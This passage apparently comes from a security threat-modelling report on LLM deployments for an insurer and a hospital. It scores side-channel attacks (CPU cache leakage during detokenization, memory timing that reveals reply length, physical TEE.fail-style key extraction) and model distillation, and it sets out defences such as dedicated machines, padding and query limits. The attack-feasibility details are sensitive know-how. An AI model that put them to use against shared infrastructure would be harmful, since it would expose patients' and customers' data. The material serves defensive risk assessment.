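The server's CPU cache is the main channel through which the text, the most important secret, can leak. The CPU turns the model's tokens back into words, and the cache attack in *Detokenization Leaks* targets this step. The attack worked on PCs, but containers on one machine can meet the same conditions, including a shared processor core.

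Both attacks get the same score:

- Identification: 3 + 5 + 0 + 0 + 1 = 9, for an expert who needs less than a month and an ordinary computer.
- Exploitation: 3 + 2 + 0 + 0 + 2 = 7, for a proficient operator who needs less than a day.

Exploitation counts here because the attacker develops the method on rented hardware and learns nothing about the insurer until the program runs beside the insurer's workload. The total of 16 just reaches Basic. The points measure effort, not harm, so recovering the name of a public model scores as highly as recovering a customer's medical history if the effort is the same.

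The rating depends most on how easily a stranger's container can get onto the same core. If the attacker can do this and finish within an hour, the score for exploitation time falls from 3 points to 0 and the total falls to 13, which receives no rating. Sharing a machine is easier in a small cluster. With random placement, an attacker on four of 20 machines has about a 51% chance of sharing at least one with a service that runs on three. An administrator can avoid this uncertainty by controlling which containers share a machine.

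Suppose the insurer now gets its own GPU, but its container still shares a server with other companies' containers. The attacker can no longer time its turns on the GPU, and the lack of memory isolation under time-slicing no longer matters. However, the CPU attack still scores 16, so the customers' text is no safer. Describing the threat only as "GPU sharing" would have led the insurer to choose this defence and overlook the CPU attack.

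The insurer instead reserves a whole machine for the service, which removes both channels. It also replaces long-lived passwords with credentials that expire quickly, because an administrator's stolen password could expose both the weights and the stored conversations. For the weights, it must also consider distillation, in which a customer could collect answers about insurance claims and train a copy on them. Copying a model's behavior on such a narrow subject should require far fewer questions than copying a general-purpose model. The insurer limits queries and looks for groups of accounts that behave alike.

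The threat model deliberately excludes the cluster's own administrators, who can read the machine's memory without a side channel. It lists anyone watching the network traffic in a separate entry.

### Deployment C: a hospital's model under confidential computing

A hospital uses a language model to draft letters about test results. It rents a whole GPU under confidential computing, and other customers rent the remaining GPUs in the same server. The hospital must protect its patients' information, including the length of each letter, because letters about worrying results are longer. The plausible attackers are a neighbouring tenant and a remote administrator at the cloud provider. Confidential computing is designed to stop the administrator from reading memory, so the remaining attacker to consider is the neighbouring tenant.

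The neighbour's dominant channel is the server's main memory, where Song and colleagues found that delays can reveal the length of replies. The neighbour must share the hospital's memory controller and find out whether the signal survives the confidential mode. To link a long letter to a particular patient, the neighbour would need further information, such as the time of an appointment.

- Identification: 5 + 5 + 0 + 0 + 1 = 11, for an expert who needs over a month to adapt the attack.
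- Exploitation: 6 + 4 + 0 + 0 + 2 = 12, for up to a month of trying to reach the right server, and an expert who can correct for drifting measurements.

The total of 23 rates as Enhanced-Basic. The hospital can improve on this cheaply by renting a GPU with enough memory for the whole model, so that it rarely writes to main memory. The hospital also pads each letter to one of a few standard lengths before releasing it, and keeps the model running until it reaches that length.

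An attacker who wants a diagnosis has easier options than a side channel. The same letters are in the hospital's records system, where a stolen password or a forgotten backup would reveal the full text. RAND's scheme of five security levels puts multifactor authentication at the first level and confidential computing at the fourth. Each level includes the measures below it, so a hospital that buys confidential computing while staff log in with only a password is adding protections in the wrong order. Distillation is a smaller concern because outsiders can't query the model.

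The most important assumption is that the provider guards the hardware honestly. If the provider is untrusted, the attacker controls the operating system and has access to the motherboard, as in TEE.fail. The equipment for that attack costs under $1,000, well within the standard category, and extracting a key takes about 15 minutes.

- Identification: 3 + 5 + 0 + 0 + 1 = 9.
- Exploitation: 0 + 2 + 0 + 0 + 2 = 4.

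The total falls from 23 to 13, so the deployment loses its rating even though its hardware and software are unchanged. The attacker also gains much more, because they can use a forged attestation to trick the hospital into sending its data to an unprotected machine. The CVSS attack vector changes from Local to Physical, which by itself would lower the severity score. A hospital that ranked its risks by that score could therefore rank the more dangerous attack lower.

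In the original threat model, the hospital knowingly excludes the provider's technicians and any government that could compel the provider to help, and relies on the data centre's guards and access records to deal with them. If the hospital does not trust the operator, it can no longer justify that exclusion, and neither padding nor a larger GPU would help. It would have to run the model on its own server in a locked room or find a provider it trusts with the hardware.
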